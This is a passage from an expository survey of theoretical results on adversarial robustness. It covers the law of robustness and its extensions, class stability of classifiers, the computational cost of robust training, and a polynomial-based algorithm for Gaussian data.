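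These numbers give only a rough idea of scale. Bubeck and Sellke's proof contains a factor of 10,000 in the exponent, which would lower the guaranteed value of L about a hundredfold. The relevant dimension may also be much smaller than the number of pixel values. If the images varied in only 100 dimensions, the estimate would fall from 150 million parameters to 5 million.

Under the law, a smooth fit requires enough parameters, but having them does not guarantee one, because a model with plenty of parameters can still have a very large Lipschitz constant. The law also does not apply to models that do not fit the noise in the labels, or to labels without noise.

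Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the law of robustness for two-layer ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor, without assuming a limit on the size of the weights. Such a network needs roughly N neurons to fit N training examples smoothly, and Shmalo constructs one with 2N neurons for well-separated points in high dimensions. The limit on weights is necessary for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke found some with unlimited weights that break the law.

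The isoperimetry assumption excludes some simple distributions, such as those with independent Laplace coordinates, which have heavier tails than Gaussian ones. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the bound to a broad family that includes these, under an extra condition on the model's capacity. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a lower bound of order N^(1/m) for any bounded distribution. With the CIFAR-10 figures this is 1.004 before constants, so the law is almost uninformative for images without some assumption about the data.

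### A law for classifiers that jump between labels

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) uses class stability, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary, instead of a Lipschitz constant. A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its scores may have one, but multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the constant by 10 without changing any predictions. Class stability is the quantity ρ(f) that Fawzi and colleagues bounded for linear and quadratic classifiers.

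Their main result covers any finite collection of classifiers on isoperimetric data, with P now standing for the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers. For a network whose weights each take one of 256 values, P is about 5.5 times the number of weights. Suppose a classifier's training error is at least t below the lowest error rate that any member of the collection achieves on the full distribution. In high dimensions, and under mild conditions on the classifiers, its stability then satisfies

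$$\rho(f) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{t}\sqrt{\frac{P}{Nm}}$$

If P is about N, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order 1/√m, which is about 0.018 for m = 3,072 and inputs of length 1. A stable fit again needs P of order Nm. The result covers networks with rounded weights, including transformers stored at finite precision, even though their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

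For networks with continuously varying weights, von Berg and colleagues had to replace this distance with the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio cannot exceed the true distance, for the same reason that a Lipschitz certificate is valid.

They tested the theory on convolutional networks and on fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer. All the networks they analysed reached at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy. Networks with step-function activations, whose scores are discontinuous, also became more stable on MNIST as width increased.

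The experiments support a link between size and stability, but they don't test the predicted threshold. The largest fully connected CIFAR-10 network has about 36 million parameters, while Nm is 154 million, and test accuracy stayed around 50%. The distances were also estimated with attacks, which can overstate them. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether a large model is enough for stability. For smooth regression, they cite a proof that it is enough for one simplified kind of network but not for another.

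### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even with enough data and parameters, finding a robust classifier can take too much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step attack in adversarial training multiplies the computation for each training step by nine. They also estimate that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take 10³⁰ operations, which would occupy 25,000 modern graphics processors for about 3,000 years.

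Better algorithms could reduce such tradeoffs for some tasks, but not all. In an example from Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), described by Yang and colleagues, finding a classifier that is both accurate and robust is much harder than finding one that is only accurate. Attacks succeed in such a case because training cannot find a robust classifier in a reasonable time, even though one exists.

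*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) proves that Gaussian data are more favourable. It considers classifiers for which the share of inputs within an ℓ2 distance r of the boundary is at most br for every r. The value of b is about 0.8 for a single flat boundary and is bounded by a constant for a ball. It grows like √(log h) for an intersection of h half-spaces and like m^(1/4) for general convex sets.

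The inputs must come from a standard Gaussian, but the labels can be arbitrary. For any chosen budget ε and tolerance t, the algorithm returns a classifier with two guarantees:

- Its error rate is at most t above the lowest achieved by any classifier in the family.
- The share of inputs within ε of its boundary is at most a constant times bε.

If bε is no larger than about t, the running time is roughly m^(b²/t²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Statistical-query algorithms need about as much time to reach the same accuracy without robustness, so by this measure robustness adds little running time.

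An earlier method achieved that accuracy by fitting a polynomial to the labels and thresholding its output. But a polynomial such as x₁x₂⋯x_k changes sign whenever one of its coordinates does, so the resulting classifier can have a far larger decision boundary than any classifier in the family. Limiting how much the polynomial varies within ε of each input would solve this, but computing that variation exactly is NP-hard.

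Lange and colleagues avoid the calculation by adding one coordinate, a, which roughly represents distance to the boundary. They look for a polynomial Q(x, a) that satisfies

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a)$$

Moving the input by some distance then changes Q no more than moving a by the same distance. As a result, for every input x′ within ε of x,

$$Q(x,-\varepsilon) \;\le\; Q(x',0) \;\le\; Q(x,\varepsilon)$$

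The algorithm fits Q(x, 0) to the labels while keeping the average gap between the two outer values small. A random threshold between 0 and 1 rarely falls inside a small gap, so few inputs end up near the boundary. Constraining the average gap still lets Q change steeply where the label changes, which a single Lipschitz limit would prevent. The full algorithm enforces the constraint only approximately and combines several thresholds into one classifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the extra coordinate.

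The result does not give a practical training method. With b = 1, t = 0.1 and m = 3,072, the running time is about 10³⁴⁹ steps, even without constants and logarithmic factors. The accuracy guarantee compares the classifier only with others that have little boundary, so it does not remove a conflict like the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Lange and colleagues extend the result to strongly log-concave distributions, a wider class of bell-shaped distributions, if an unproven assumption about polynomial approximation holds. With no assumption about the distribution, learning this family can require exponentially many examples.
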